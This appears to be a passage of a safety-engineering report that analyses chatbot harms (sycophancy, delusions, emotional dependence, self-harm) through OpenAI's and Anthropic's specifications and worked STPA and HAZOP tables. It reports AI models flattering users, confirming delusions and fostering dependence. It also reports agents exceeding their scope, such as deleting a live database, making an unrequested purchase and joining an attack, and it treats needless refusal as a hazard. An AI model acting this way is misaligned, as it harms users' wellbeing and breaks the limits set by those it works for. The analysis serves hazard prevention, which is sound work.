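- **Execution errors:** the model understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.
- **Harmful instructions:** the model does harm by doing what a user or developer asks, such as helping with a violent act or giving instructions for self-harm.

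The agent incidents fit these categories well, and better than the conversational cases do. OpenAI's example of the over-thorough desktop clean-up falls under misaligned goals.

| Case | Closest category | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Misaligned goals | The model understood the task, and no third party misled it |
| Delusions | Execution errors | The false belief often starts with the user, and the model builds on it |
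| Emotional dependence | None | Every reply can be accurate, legal and welcome |
| Self-harm | Harmful instructions | A user in danger may never ask for anything dangerous |

In October 2025 OpenAI kept the three categories but added "misalignment" to the possible causes of a wrong objective. This could cover flattery, since a model that has learned to seek approval arguably has a misaligned goal. But OpenAI still suggested following the chain of command, considering the user's intentions and asking questions where appropriate. These remedies don't help much when the user enjoys the flattery and wants more.

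The same edition introduced the clauses on delusions and real-world ties, so OpenAI could evidently write such clauses without a category for them. OpenAI also presented the categories as broad headings in an overview, not as a checklist. Still, someone who used them to search for hazards would have had little reason to consider emotional dependence.

OpenAI worded its most general commitments, the "red-line principles", in a similar way. It said that its models should never be "used to facilitate" severe harms, and promised not to let people use them for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This wording fits a propagandist using a chatbot better than it fits a chatbot that gradually draws a lonely man away from his friends when nobody is using it against him. According to thezvi, the October 2026 revision left these principles unchanged.

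### How a focus on misuse can hide harm to the user

A typical case of misuse involves a user and a separate victim. To show why broad goals aren't enough, OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants help harming another person. Helping the user then conflicts with preventing harm, and the Spec sets out which takes priority. If the user is also the victim, his wishes still have authority, and nobody else in the conversation represents his interests. OpenAI described its assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and tools don't normally check for overuse.

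Developers also sort many of their rules by the kind of content they forbid. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 prohibitions by heading, and they include information hazards, erotica and gore, and hateful content. Meta's standards for conversations with children likewise depended on how explicit the words were. Sorting by content works for bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous whoever reads them. It doesn't work for a sentence like "you may have found something important", which is reasonable to tell a doctoral student with a good result but bad to tell a man who hasn't slept for two nights and believes he has solved physics.

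OpenAI also thought about these rules largely in terms of refusal. When it announced the February edition, it said that the section "Stay in bounds" should cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. A complete list of those reasons could still leave out flattery, since the man with the novelty gift business deserved a more honest answer rather than a refusal. OpenAI did cover flattery in a separate part of the Spec about seeking the truth, but its blocking tests concentrated on the dangers that call for refusal.

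Reinforcement learning also rates one response at a time. This is often enough to catch misuse, because a single response can contain all the instructions someone needs to cause harm. But a delusion or an attachment may develop over hundreds of responses, each only slightly too agreeable. Developers can test long conversations, as *DelusionEval* did, but these tests cost more and are harder to score.

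Finally, OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign that a model was good for them. This inference is usually right for ordinary users, since people tend to like answers that solve their problems. It clearly fails for a bomb-maker, whose approval shows only that he got what he wanted. It also fails, less obviously, for someone who is happy with the chatbot while his life gets worse. OpenAI used its safety tests mainly to find users with bad intentions and its A/B test to find dissatisfied users, so both could miss him.

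### Evidence that OpenAI considered harm to users

The focus on misuse only partly explains the oversight, because OpenAI had considered harm to the user before the April 2025 update. It already tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health, and its risk categories mentioned self-harm and wrong doses of medicine. In February it also wrote that no idea was off limits for discussion so long as the model wasn't causing "significant harm to the user or others", although its example of such harm was carrying out acts of terrorism.

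These facts support the narrower claim that OpenAI paid attention to harm to users when they asked for something dangerous or when a wrong fact could injure them, but much less to legal, pleasant conversations that could change someone for the worse.

Adam Raine's case fits even the narrower claim poorly. He talked explicitly about suicide, and OpenAI had prohibited its models from encouraging suicide and had tested them on it. The focus on misuse may still have contributed, since the 2024 Spec grouped self-harm with weapons. If staff thought of suicide mainly as a subject to withhold information about, they might have neglected what else a model should do for someone who raises it every day. But this is speculative, because OpenAI's default guidance did address emotional support. A better explanation is that its safeguards were weak in long conversations.

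Sycophancy also complicates the claim, because the Spec already included a principle against it by February 2025. That month, OpenAI said it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test adherence to each principle in the Spec, so it may have had some prompts about sycophancy before the GPT-4o update in April. Yet no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy at the time of the update. For this hazard, the emphasis on misuse seems to have affected which tests could stop a release much more than it affected the written rules.

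### Anthropic's principles and constitution

Anthropic's earlier rules show that a developer could consider users' attachment to chatbots before the incidents of 2025. The company's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of short principles that a model used during training to choose between possible answers. Anthropic took some from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and adapted others from rules DeepMind wrote for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot announced in 2022. One principle adapted from Sparrow's rules was to choose the answer least intended to build a relationship with the user.

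This principle was crude. Applied strictly, it would have discouraged ordinary warmth, and it didn't mention the user's relationships with other people, which matter more. But it addressed part of the hazard of emotional dependence more than two years before OpenAI wrote its clause on real-world ties. Many of the other principles concerned objectionable content, such as racist, toxic or illegal answers.

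In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

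Reflective endorsement is a better standard than approval, because a man can give every reply a thumbs-up and later wish he had spent those evenings with his friends. But Claude has to guess what he will think later, and a wrong guess could make its reply indulgent or condescending. The 2026 constitution also came after the incidents, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic foresaw them. Better principles also don't guarantee better behaviour. Claude was among the 11 models in which Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, and as a group those models affirmed users far more often than people did.

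Observers disagree about whether OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 revision as echoing Anthropic's approach. thezvi thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He also regrets that passages about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI treated as guidance on style, were removed or reduced.

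Both approaches have advantages for handling harm to the user. A model with a settled concern for people might notice a danger that nobody had written down. But an evaluator can check a reply more easily against a rule, such as OpenAI's ban on claiming a special bond with a lonely user, than against a virtue, so there is little reason to rely on character alone once a hazard is known.

### Commercial pressure and new uses

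Commercial pressure is a rival explanation. Flattery and dependence can bring users back, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI set a target for daily users in October 2025. A company with such a target has a motive not to look too closely at why people return. Commercial pressure probably helps explain why OpenAI launched the April update, when it gave user approval more weight than the doubts of expert testers.

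Commercial incentives explain the written rules less well. OpenAI published its clause against sycophancy in February 2025, when it had just as much reason to want users to return. It also had no dedicated clause on side effects until September 2025, although nobody profits when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

Commercial motives could also have produced the focus on misuse. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that explained how to make nerve gas would quickly make the news, while a user who gradually stopped seeing his friends would attract little attention unless somebody sued. A company worried about its reputation would naturally address misuse first, even if it also cared sincerely about harm to users.

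OpenAI has since made some commitments against its own short-term interests. In March 2026 it said it would put benefit to users ahead of revenue and of time on the site that doesn't help them. Under the October 2026 Spec, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, ChatGPT must not push a paid plan on free users who are short of money and only need coding advice and help with their emails. An evaluator can easily test the rule about paid plans, but the commitment about time on the site is harder to check because someone has to decide what time on the site benefited the user.

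OpenAI offered another explanation, that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT widely for deeply personal advice. This is partly convincing, because a rare problem becomes much more serious when hundreds of millions of people use a product. But growth in use doesn't explain why the company lacked a sycophancy test after years of published research on sycophancy, or why it didn't add a release test after a warning about attachment in August 2024. By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, this kind of use was no longer new enough to be much of an excuse. OpenAI later recalled saying at the time that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

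### Restraint about paternalism

OpenAI also had a principled reason to interfere less, since the first general principle in its February 2025 Spec was to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users. The Decoder reported that the new edition moved away from extreme caution on sensitive topics and included plans for a "grown-up mode" that would allow some adult content. Many users had reason to welcome this, because a chatbot that answers a question about wine with a warning about alcoholism is irritating and not obviously safer.

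This restraint explains some of the wording. OpenAI let users override the sycophancy clause, and its early guidance on changing people's minds protected their right to be wrong. But the restraint doesn't explain the missing tests, because a developer can measure how often a new model flatters people without restricting what anyone may ask or believe.

The appeal to autonomy is also weaker for flattery than for most harms. If someone asks whether to invest $30,000 in a bad business, the model can tell him the business is bad and still help him write the plan. He still makes the choice, and he is better informed. Praising the idea gives him no extra freedom and makes him more likely to choose something he doesn't really want.

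In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may hold back a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. These exceptions come close to the cases of teenagers, delusions and mania.

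Mill's distinction supports treating users differently, but it is hard for a model to tell them apart. If it treats every excited user as manic, it will insult many people who have just had good news. Asking an excited person how he has been sleeping is a small intrusion if the model is wrong about him, but refusing to book his flight is a larger one. Developers can therefore use questions and warnings quite freely and reserve refusals for stronger evidence.

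OpenAI took a similar position in October 2026. In the passage thezvi quotes, it says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about his later feelings as his decision.

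A model asked to stop a user from ordering sweets on impulse has to work out which orders are impulsive. According to Clubic, it should not ask him for confirmation when he orders cupcakes for his child's class. This seems right, because his instruction was about his own impulses. The same approach is harder to apply when a chatbot has become a substitute for friends, because the user may never have asked for help with that.

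### Do the new categories close the gap?

The October 2026 Spec replaced the three categories of risk. The new ones, as thezvi lists them, are manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT (which OpenAI previously called "the assistant"), and harmful instructions from users or developers.

Flattery and agreement with delusions fit the second category much better than they fitted the old ones, because a model's conduct can now count as a failure even if it understood the task and got its facts right. But the category also covers a wrong dose of medicine, a deleted folder and a declaration of love, so it is too broad to help much in looking for hazards. thezvi would split it in two, to keep the distinction between misaligned goals and execution errors, or else divide harmful instructions.

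Even his four categories would sort risks by where they come from, not by who gets hurt. That works poorly for emotional dependence, which can develop from a user's loneliness, a friendly model, a memory feature and a training process that rewards approval. Attributing it to the model alone might lead a developer to rewrite the model's replies and leave the other causes in place. Asking separately about harm to the user in every category would make the hazard harder to miss.

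Other parts of the revision plainly include the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. These descriptions are general, so their value depends on whether OpenAI turns them into examples and tests.

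In one of the new examples, on sycophancy, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should explain the arguments on both sides instead of quietly slanting its answer. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

At the same time, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, the company wants style to adapt to each person, and it treats users' feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. That is sensible for answer length or bullet points. Praise is harder to classify, because it can be either style or a judgement about the user's work. If someone responds warmly every time ChatGPT calls his theory brilliant, the model could treat this as a stylistic preference for enthusiasm, even though the rule on objectivity should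 stop it from endorsing the theory.

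## STPA applied to the chatbot incidents

OpenAI's three categories of risk started from what might go wrong with the model or the request, and a user who slowly comes to depend on a pleasant chatbot did not fit well into any of them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with a list of what people could lose. The analyst then examines everyone and everything that could cause or prevent each loss, including the company, the product and the user. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method step by step, mostly with examples from aviation.

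### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts mostly divide a system into parts, work out how each part could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas think this works badly for systems that depend on software, because such a system can be dangerous even when every part does what its designers wanted.

One of their examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as a car parked on a ferry does. The devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, although no part of any car had failed. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

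In another example, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not cover them, which is equivalent to a missing clause in a model specification.

Similarly, the thumbs-up button, the training and the memory feature can each work as intended yet together produce a chatbot that agrees with a sick man's delusions. Leveson and Thomas point out that studying parts separately assumes they behave the same alone as together and have no feedback loops between them. Neither assumption held for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which changes that looked good separately worked badly together.

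*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can help to anticipate. In a later set of slides with the same title, Thomas (2024) adds that breaking a system down into its functions doesn't help to find a function that nobody included, or one that is unsafe as designed. In a language model specification, the first fault corresponds to a missing clause and the second to a permissive one.

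Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at a lower cost. These claims deserve some caution because Leveson and Thomas promote STPA, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at their own field's workshops.

### The four steps

An aircraft's automatic brakes, which Leveson and Thomas use throughout their tutorial, show how the steps fit together.

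1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst names the losses, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint: the aircraft must keep its distance. A hazard should not name a broken part, because that would narrow the search too early.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst maps who controls what. A controller (a pilot, a computer, a manager) takes control actions and receives feedback. It also has a process model, meaning its picture of the current situation, and a way of deciding what to do. The map does not assume that anyone obeys.
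3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks when it would cause a hazard to take it, not to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might take an unsafe action, and why a safe action might have no effect.

For example, an aircraft is unsafe if its automatic brakes do not engage after landing. This could happen if the wheels briefly stop turning while the anti-skid system is working. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, so the computer treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The designers have to prevent this even though the sensor has not failed.

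### Published uses on AI systems

Engineers use STPA on aircraft, cars and railways, but its use on the most capable AI systems is recent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a case in which a company lets an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness do research with access to private code. The main loss to prevent was theft of the code. A control action could usually be unsafe in several ways. For example, staff could shut the agent down too late, unnecessarily, or for too long.

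Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured search may miss, and suggests using it alongside existing tests and safety procedures. The case came from a published sketch of a safety argument, not a running system, so it shows that analysts can apply the method to advanced AI, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

The paper also reports that AI companies' current safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. OpenAI's account of how it revises the Model Spec fits this description.

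There is some evidence from ordinary software that STPA helps in practice. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers used STPA to examine the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents had they been discovered earlier. For AI, Mylius cites Rismani and colleagues, who traced unsafe control actions to losses in narrow systems, and Ayvali, who applied STPA to AI development.

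Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, come closer to the subject of model specifications. They built a tool in which language models draft hazard analyses, then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a report going out with unresolved errors and a missing record of what the model had been asked. From these hazards they derived a "constitution" of 29 rules, eight for the system around the model and 21 for the analysis it writes. They linked each rule to the code that enforces it.

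The 21 writing rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 adversarial tests. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. This is modest evidence that rules derived from specific hazards can work better than general instructions, at least for this tool.

The results depended heavily on which models did the analysis. Two strong models' analysis of the tool's design covered all eight machinery rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules, while a weaker pair's covered three and 12 respectively. Tetteh and colleagues measured coverage by matching wording, which can't establish that the reasoning was sound. They also reported that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

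*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is instead about using language models to help engineers draft unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for any system. Neither Mylius nor Tetteh and colleagues examined how a chatbot affects the person talking to it.

### A worked example: a chat assistant with memory

This analysis is an original, untested worked example, not an OpenAI document. It considers what an analyst could have known about an assistant like ChatGPT on 31 March 2025, before the sycophantic update. By then researchers had shown that training on human approval can encourage flattery, and OpenAI had warned that users might become attached to a model that remembers them. Østergaard had suggested that chatbots might feed delusions, and Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death. Choosing the right hazards is easier now because we know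 what happened next.

Four losses matter here. Someone may die or be injured, a user may become mentally ill or more ill, a user may lose relationships, work or savings, and people may lose help that does them good. The last one is important because an assistant that refuses to discuss anything sad would avoid some of the other losses at their expense. Four hazards could lead to these losses:

- **False belief:** the assistant makes a user more confident of something false that he may act on.
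- **Displacement:** conversations with the assistant replace sleep, or people the user depends on.
- **Unaided danger:** a user in danger talks to the assistant, and nothing brings him closer to help.
- **Lost help:** the assistant refuses or abandons people it could safely help.

Inverting the first hazard gives the constraint that the assistant must not make users more confident of something false that they may act on. This constraint covers both flattery and delusions, and it concerns the effect on the user, so the analyst can apply it without first deciding whether the subject is business, physics or the television news.

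The system includes the company, the product and the conversation, because the company can change all of these. The company can't control whether a user has bipolar disorder or lives alone. STPA treats these conditions as part of the worst-case environment, which the analyst assumes will sometimes occur.

### The control structure

The table shows the main controllers, starting with those that have the most authority over the product. The entries on leadership and releases are partly guesses, because OpenAI did not describe its release process in detail until May 2025, though its staff would not have had to guess.

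| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it receives | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Goals, budgets, launch dates | Usage, revenue, test summaries, press reports | Harm that nobody reports |
| Training staff | Which replies earn a reward | Ratings of replies | What users did afterwards |
| Staff who approve releases | Whether to launch, delay or withdraw a version | Test scores, testers' impressions, early users' reactions | Effects that take weeks |
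| Model | What to write next | The conversation and saved memories | Sleep, illness or isolation that the user does not mention |
| User | What to ask, when to stop, what to act on | The model's replies and events in his life | Whether the model would have praised any idea |
| Family, friends and doctors | What advice and help to give the user | What they see and what he tells them | What the model has been telling him |

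Leveson and Thomas write that drawing the control structure can reveal flaws before the analysis begins, such as controllers that lack the feedback they need and feedback that goes to people who can't act on it. Both flaws appear here. A user's sister may notice that he has stopped sleeping, but she has no influence over the model or the company. The model, which could respond differently, has no access to what she has seen.

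The relationship between the model and the user is hard to place in the control structure. OpenAI's chain of command gives the user authority over the model, so strictly speaking the user's messages are control actions and the model's replies are feedback. Flattery is then inaccurate feedback, and a user who trusts it has a faulty process model. The example instead treats replies as the model's control actions, because a developer can train the model to choose them differently. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices rarely affect the results much, since a problem missed when analyzing the control actions will turn up when analyzing the feedback.

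### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action needs a context, because no reply or release is dangerous in every situation. Leveson and Thomas require the context to be the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes it is. So the analyst writes "while the user is becoming manic", even though the model can't observe this, and asks in the next step how the model could detect it. A drafter who considers only what the model can observe may never ask what other information it needs.

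| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | The model endorses a grand theory while the user is becoming manic | False belief |
| Taken | The model returns a declaration of love while the user is withdrawing from his friends | Displacement |
| Taken | Staff release a version that agrees more readily, while people in crisis are among its users | False belief |
| Not taken | The model raises no doubts when a user is about to put his savings into a hopeless business | False belief |
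| Not taken | The model does not mention outside help when a suicidal user only hints at his plans | Unaided danger |
| Wrong time or order | The model praises a false discovery before asking for evidence | False belief |
| Wrong time or order | The model first suggests seeing other people when the user has nobody left to see | Displacement |
| Wrong time or order | Staff release a version for emotional conversations before testing long ones | All four |
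| Too long | The model continues an intimate exchange all night when the user badly needs sleep | Displacement |
| Too long | Staff keep a version in service while it is confirming users' delusions | False belief |
| Stopped too soon | The model suggests help once, then drops the subject while the danger continues | Unaided danger |
| Stopped too soon | Staff abruptly withdraw a version to which users are attached | Lost help |

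The rows on timing and duration are the most useful addition to a specification. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites recent studies that found psychological risk often builds over many turns rather than coming from a single unsafe response. It also describes emerging evidence that abrupt refusals can cause distress, which supports treating withdrawal of help as a hazard too.

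OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec already addressed when to warn a user about physical danger, using the example of a user on a video call who leaves food cooking and walks away. Warning him about the pan immediately would be too early, but staying silent when black smoke rises would break the rule. The spec had no comparable example in which a user's theory or mood gradually becomes more alarming.

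### From causes to requirements

The analyst next asks why each unsafe action might occur. For example, a model might endorse a user's grand theory while he is becoming manic. One cause is that he sounds cheerful and hasn't mentioned his health, so nothing in the conversation clearly distinguishes him from a happy amateur physicist. Another is that he has told the model to stop doubting him, and this instruction could override the user-level sycophancy clause.

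A third cause is training on users' ratings. If the manic user gives the endorsement a thumbs-up, the rating accurately records that he liked it but doesn't show whether it was good for him. The aircraft's wheel sensor has the same fault, since it measures the wheels correctly but the computer needs information about the aircraft. More ratings would not fix this, just as a more precise wheel sensor would not help the brakes.

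An outside analyst in March 2025 could not have known about the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI first disclosed in its May account. But the scenario requires only that approval influences training, and OpenAI had said publicly that it trained models on people's ratings.

Each scenario then leads to a requirement, and the requirement belongs wherever somebody can act on the cause:

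| Scenario | Requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A manic user sounds happy, so the model treats his theory as a hobby | When large claims appear with lost sleep or sudden plans, ask about them before helping further | Specification |
| The user orders the model to believe him | No user instruction may permit the model to confirm a delusion | Specification, at the highest authority level |
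| Ratings report approval and not wellbeing | Score agreement with false claims separately, and do not let approval outweigh that score | Reward signals |
| Average results hide a few badly affected users | Hold a release if it fails long tests with simulated vulnerable users, using a limit set beforehand | Release decision |
| Leaders want more daily use, so staff treat long sessions as success | Do not count more time spent as evidence for a launch | Release decision |
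| Memory carries an invented discovery into the next conversation | Store it as the user's claim, not as a fact | Product |
| The user talks all night in several separate chats, so no chat looks long | Count time across chats and offer a break | Product |
| The model recommends help, and the user ignores it | With the user's advance consent, alert a person he has chosen if the danger persists | Product |

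In the final row, the model acts correctly but the harm still happens, so an evaluator who grades replies would give it full marks. STPA explicitly covers such cases, since a safe control action can still fail to reach its target.

Only two of the eight requirements belong mainly in the specification, though the exact count depends on how finely an analyst divides the scenarios. A company that responds to every incident by adding a clause will therefore probably miss many of the causes. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking because it did not show the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed longer and harder than they needed to. The owners could have blamed the pilots or fitted stronger pedals, but the best repair was to supply the missing feedback.

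Some requirements are also much easier to test than others. The requirement on simulated users resembles a method in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), in which a language model plays a user with a given psychological vulnerability and conversational aim. The audit scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for qualities including sycophancy and the risk of dependence. The vulnerability supplies the context of an unsafe control action, and the score shows whether the chatbot took that action. A developer could turn many rows of the earlier table into tests this way, though not those about missing sleep or real friends.

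### Comparison with the rules OpenAI added

The clause on delusions and mania that OpenAI added in October 2025 closely matches the first two requirements. It has the model look for possible signs of mania, and users cannot switch the clause off. OpenAI's preferred answer to the sleepless user who wanted a flight to Iceland is almost exactly the behaviour the analysis requires. OpenAI also extended the self-harm clause to indirect statements, which matches the row about a suicidal user who only hints.

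On the same day, OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties", which addresses displacement but goes further than the worked example, in which it is unsafe for the model to return affection to someone who is withdrawing from his friends. OpenAI bars the model from starting a flirtation with anyone. The broader rule is probably better here, because the model usually can't tell who is withdrawing, and few users lose anything if it waits to be asked.

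Several of the other requirements correspond to changes OpenAI made outside the Spec. It used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5, in line with the third requirement. It added tests for emotional reliance and delusions but did not publish a limit that would stop a release. Its alerts to parents resemble the last requirement but cover only teenagers with linked accounts.

The October clauses leave out most of what the analysis found about duration. They contain no rule for a user who mentions a third cancelled evening, or who returns to the same invented theory for a month. OpenAI's graded examples about the newscasters come closest, since the right answer changes as the user becomes more distressed, but each example is a single message. The Spec does not cover the memory feature or the sudden withdrawal of a model.

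### What the worked example misses

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. That is plausible, because an action must be either absent or present, and if present it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof doesn't cover the list of actions or the contexts, which the analyst supplies, so an action the analyst leaves out will not appear under any of the four types.

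This happened in the worked example, which has no row for what the model tells users about itself. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can strengthen both a user's attachment and a user's delusion, and such claims were common in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Unlike the analysis, OpenAI's February 2025 Spec already addressed such claims, with a guideline that the model should not make confident claims about its own subjective experience or deny having any.

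The example also omits age. Garcia's lawsuit was public by March 2025, so an analyst had good reason to treat teenagers as a separate context and might then have arrived at rules like those OpenAI adopted in December. Another missing case is a user who presents dangerous questions as research for a story, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) collects harmful patterns in conversations with mental health chatbots, which makes it an independent check on the worked example. The example covers some of these patterns, such as missing a veiled reference to suicide ("I'm ready to go home") or agreeing that everything is as terrible as the user fears. It does not cover a chatbot that switches between the roles of friend, peer and therapist until the user no longer knows what kind of relationship he is in. It also leaves out suggesting a diagnosis, and trying a technique such as exposure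 therapy on someone the chatbot has not properly assessed.

STPA also does not estimate how likely anything is, so it was possible to analyse emotional dependence in March 2025, when nobody had good figures. The figures are still poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies. But a company can't fix everything at once, and it can't tell from the tables whether praise that comes too early harms more people than an abrupt withdrawal. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which puts suicide above wasted time but doesn't help a company decide which of two possible causes of suicide to address first.

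Some of the omissions are easy to repair, since Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their lists as they go. If analysts add "describe itself to the user" as a control action, they can quickly find new rows by applying the four types of unsafe control action. The model might tell a lonely user that it loves him, or fail to say that it is a machine when he has begun to doubt that it is one. It might also remind him that it is a machine so often that he stops confiding in it when he is in danger.

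## HAZOP applied to the chatbot incidents

A Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a system is supposed to do, whereas the STPA example started from what people could lose. A team goes through the system part by part, using a short list of words such as MORE, LESS and NO to imagine how each part could behave differently than intended.

### Guide words and worksheets

HAZOP began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). In 1963, a three-person team spent four months examining the plans for a phenol plant, meeting three days a week. Engineers have since applied the method well beyond chemicals. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has worked examples on train protection, emergency planning and a procedure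 for sounding the horn in a railway yard.

A team usually includes a designer, a user, some specialists, a recorder and a leader who had no part in the design. The team first agrees on the design intent of each part, meaning what it should do and within what limits. They then combine each part's parameters, such as flow or temperature, with guide words. The seven basic guide words are NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN.

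For example, a pipe might be meant to carry 100 litres of cooling water a minute to a reactor. Combining NO with "flow" gives a deviation in which no water arrives. The team looks for a cause (the pump has stopped), a consequence (the reactor overheats) and any existing safeguard (a temperature alarm). If the alarm would leave the operators too little time to respond, the team records an action, such as fitting a second pump. Then it moves on to MORE flow. The work is slow, and a medium-sized plant with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping needs around 40 meetings.

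### Parameters for a language model

Analysts have to choose new parameters to apply HAZOP to conversations, which have no pressure or temperature. Agreement is an obvious one, given the incidents involving flattery and delusions. It should cover moods as well as claims, because *TherapyProbe* found chatbots that reflected users' negative feelings back at them without offering any way to cope. Length should also be a parameter because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and so should intimacy, because a user can become dependent on a chatbot even if it never says anything false.

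Claimed authority means what the model claims to be and to know. A user may follow bad advice because he thinks it comes from something like a doctor, or believe a declaration of love because he thinks the model is conscious. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers and checks, among other things, whether the chatbots misrepresent their clinical authority or discourage professional care.

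A designer can easily take for granted who the user is and that a user in danger will be referred to human help, so both items are also worth including.

For agents, the important parameters are scope, reversibility and the number of actions. The number of actions matters because even a rare mistake becomes likely with enough chances to occur. The number of agents in OpenAI's hacking test mattered for the same reason.

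### Ten deviations

This table is an original illustration. A real worksheet would also have columns for consequences and actions.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Matching incident | Safeguard missing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE agreement: the model endorses a bad plan or a false belief | Training on users' approval | GPT-4o update; delusional conversations of 2025 | Release test for sycophancy; clause on delusions |
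| MORE length: the conversation runs to hundreds of messages | The user returns to one subject every day | Adam Raine's conversations | Adequate tests of long conversations |
| MORE intimacy: the model acts like a partner or an only friend | Users reward warmth | Emotional reliance on GPT-4o | Clause on the user's other relationships; release test |
| MORE claimed authority: the model says it is conscious | Roleplay, or a user who wants it to be true | Delusional conversations of 2025 | Any rule stronger than a guideline |
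| NO referral to human help: warnings reach nobody who can act | Software flags messages that nobody follows up | Adam Raine, by his parents' account | Process for acting on flags |
| OTHER THAN the intended user: the user is a child | The company relies on the age users give | Adam Raine, aged 16 | Section on teenagers; reliable age check |
| MORE scope: an agent buys when asked to compare prices | The agent misreads the request | Operator's egg purchase | Approval for payments enforced outside the model |
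| LESS reversibility: an agent deletes live data | The agent has access it doesn't need | Replit's database deletion | Separate development and live databases |
| MORE actions: hundreds of agents join an attack | The agents can share what they find | Attack on Hugging Face | Isolation that worked |
| REVERSE agreement: the model argues against whatever the user says | Training penalises agreement too heavily | None known | No incident to judge by |

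In the first row, the deviation is that the model praises a hopeless business plan, the cause is training on approval, and the consequence is that the user loses his savings. OpenAI had one safeguard, the sycophancy clause, but no release test checked whether the model followed it. The action is to write that test and decide in advance what score would stop a launch.

PART OF is a better guide word than NO for the referral row, because it covers the case where the model gives a helpline number and nothing else happens. OpenAI's specification already told the model to suggest crisis resources, and by the company's account ChatGPT often did so with Adam Raine. A team that asked only about NO referral might therefore have found the clause satisfactory and moved on. *SAFE-Teen* sets a higher standard, with criteria that include whether the chatbot checks for immediate danger and suggests a *feasible*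 route to protection. A helpline may not be feasible for a teenager who is afraid of being overheard.

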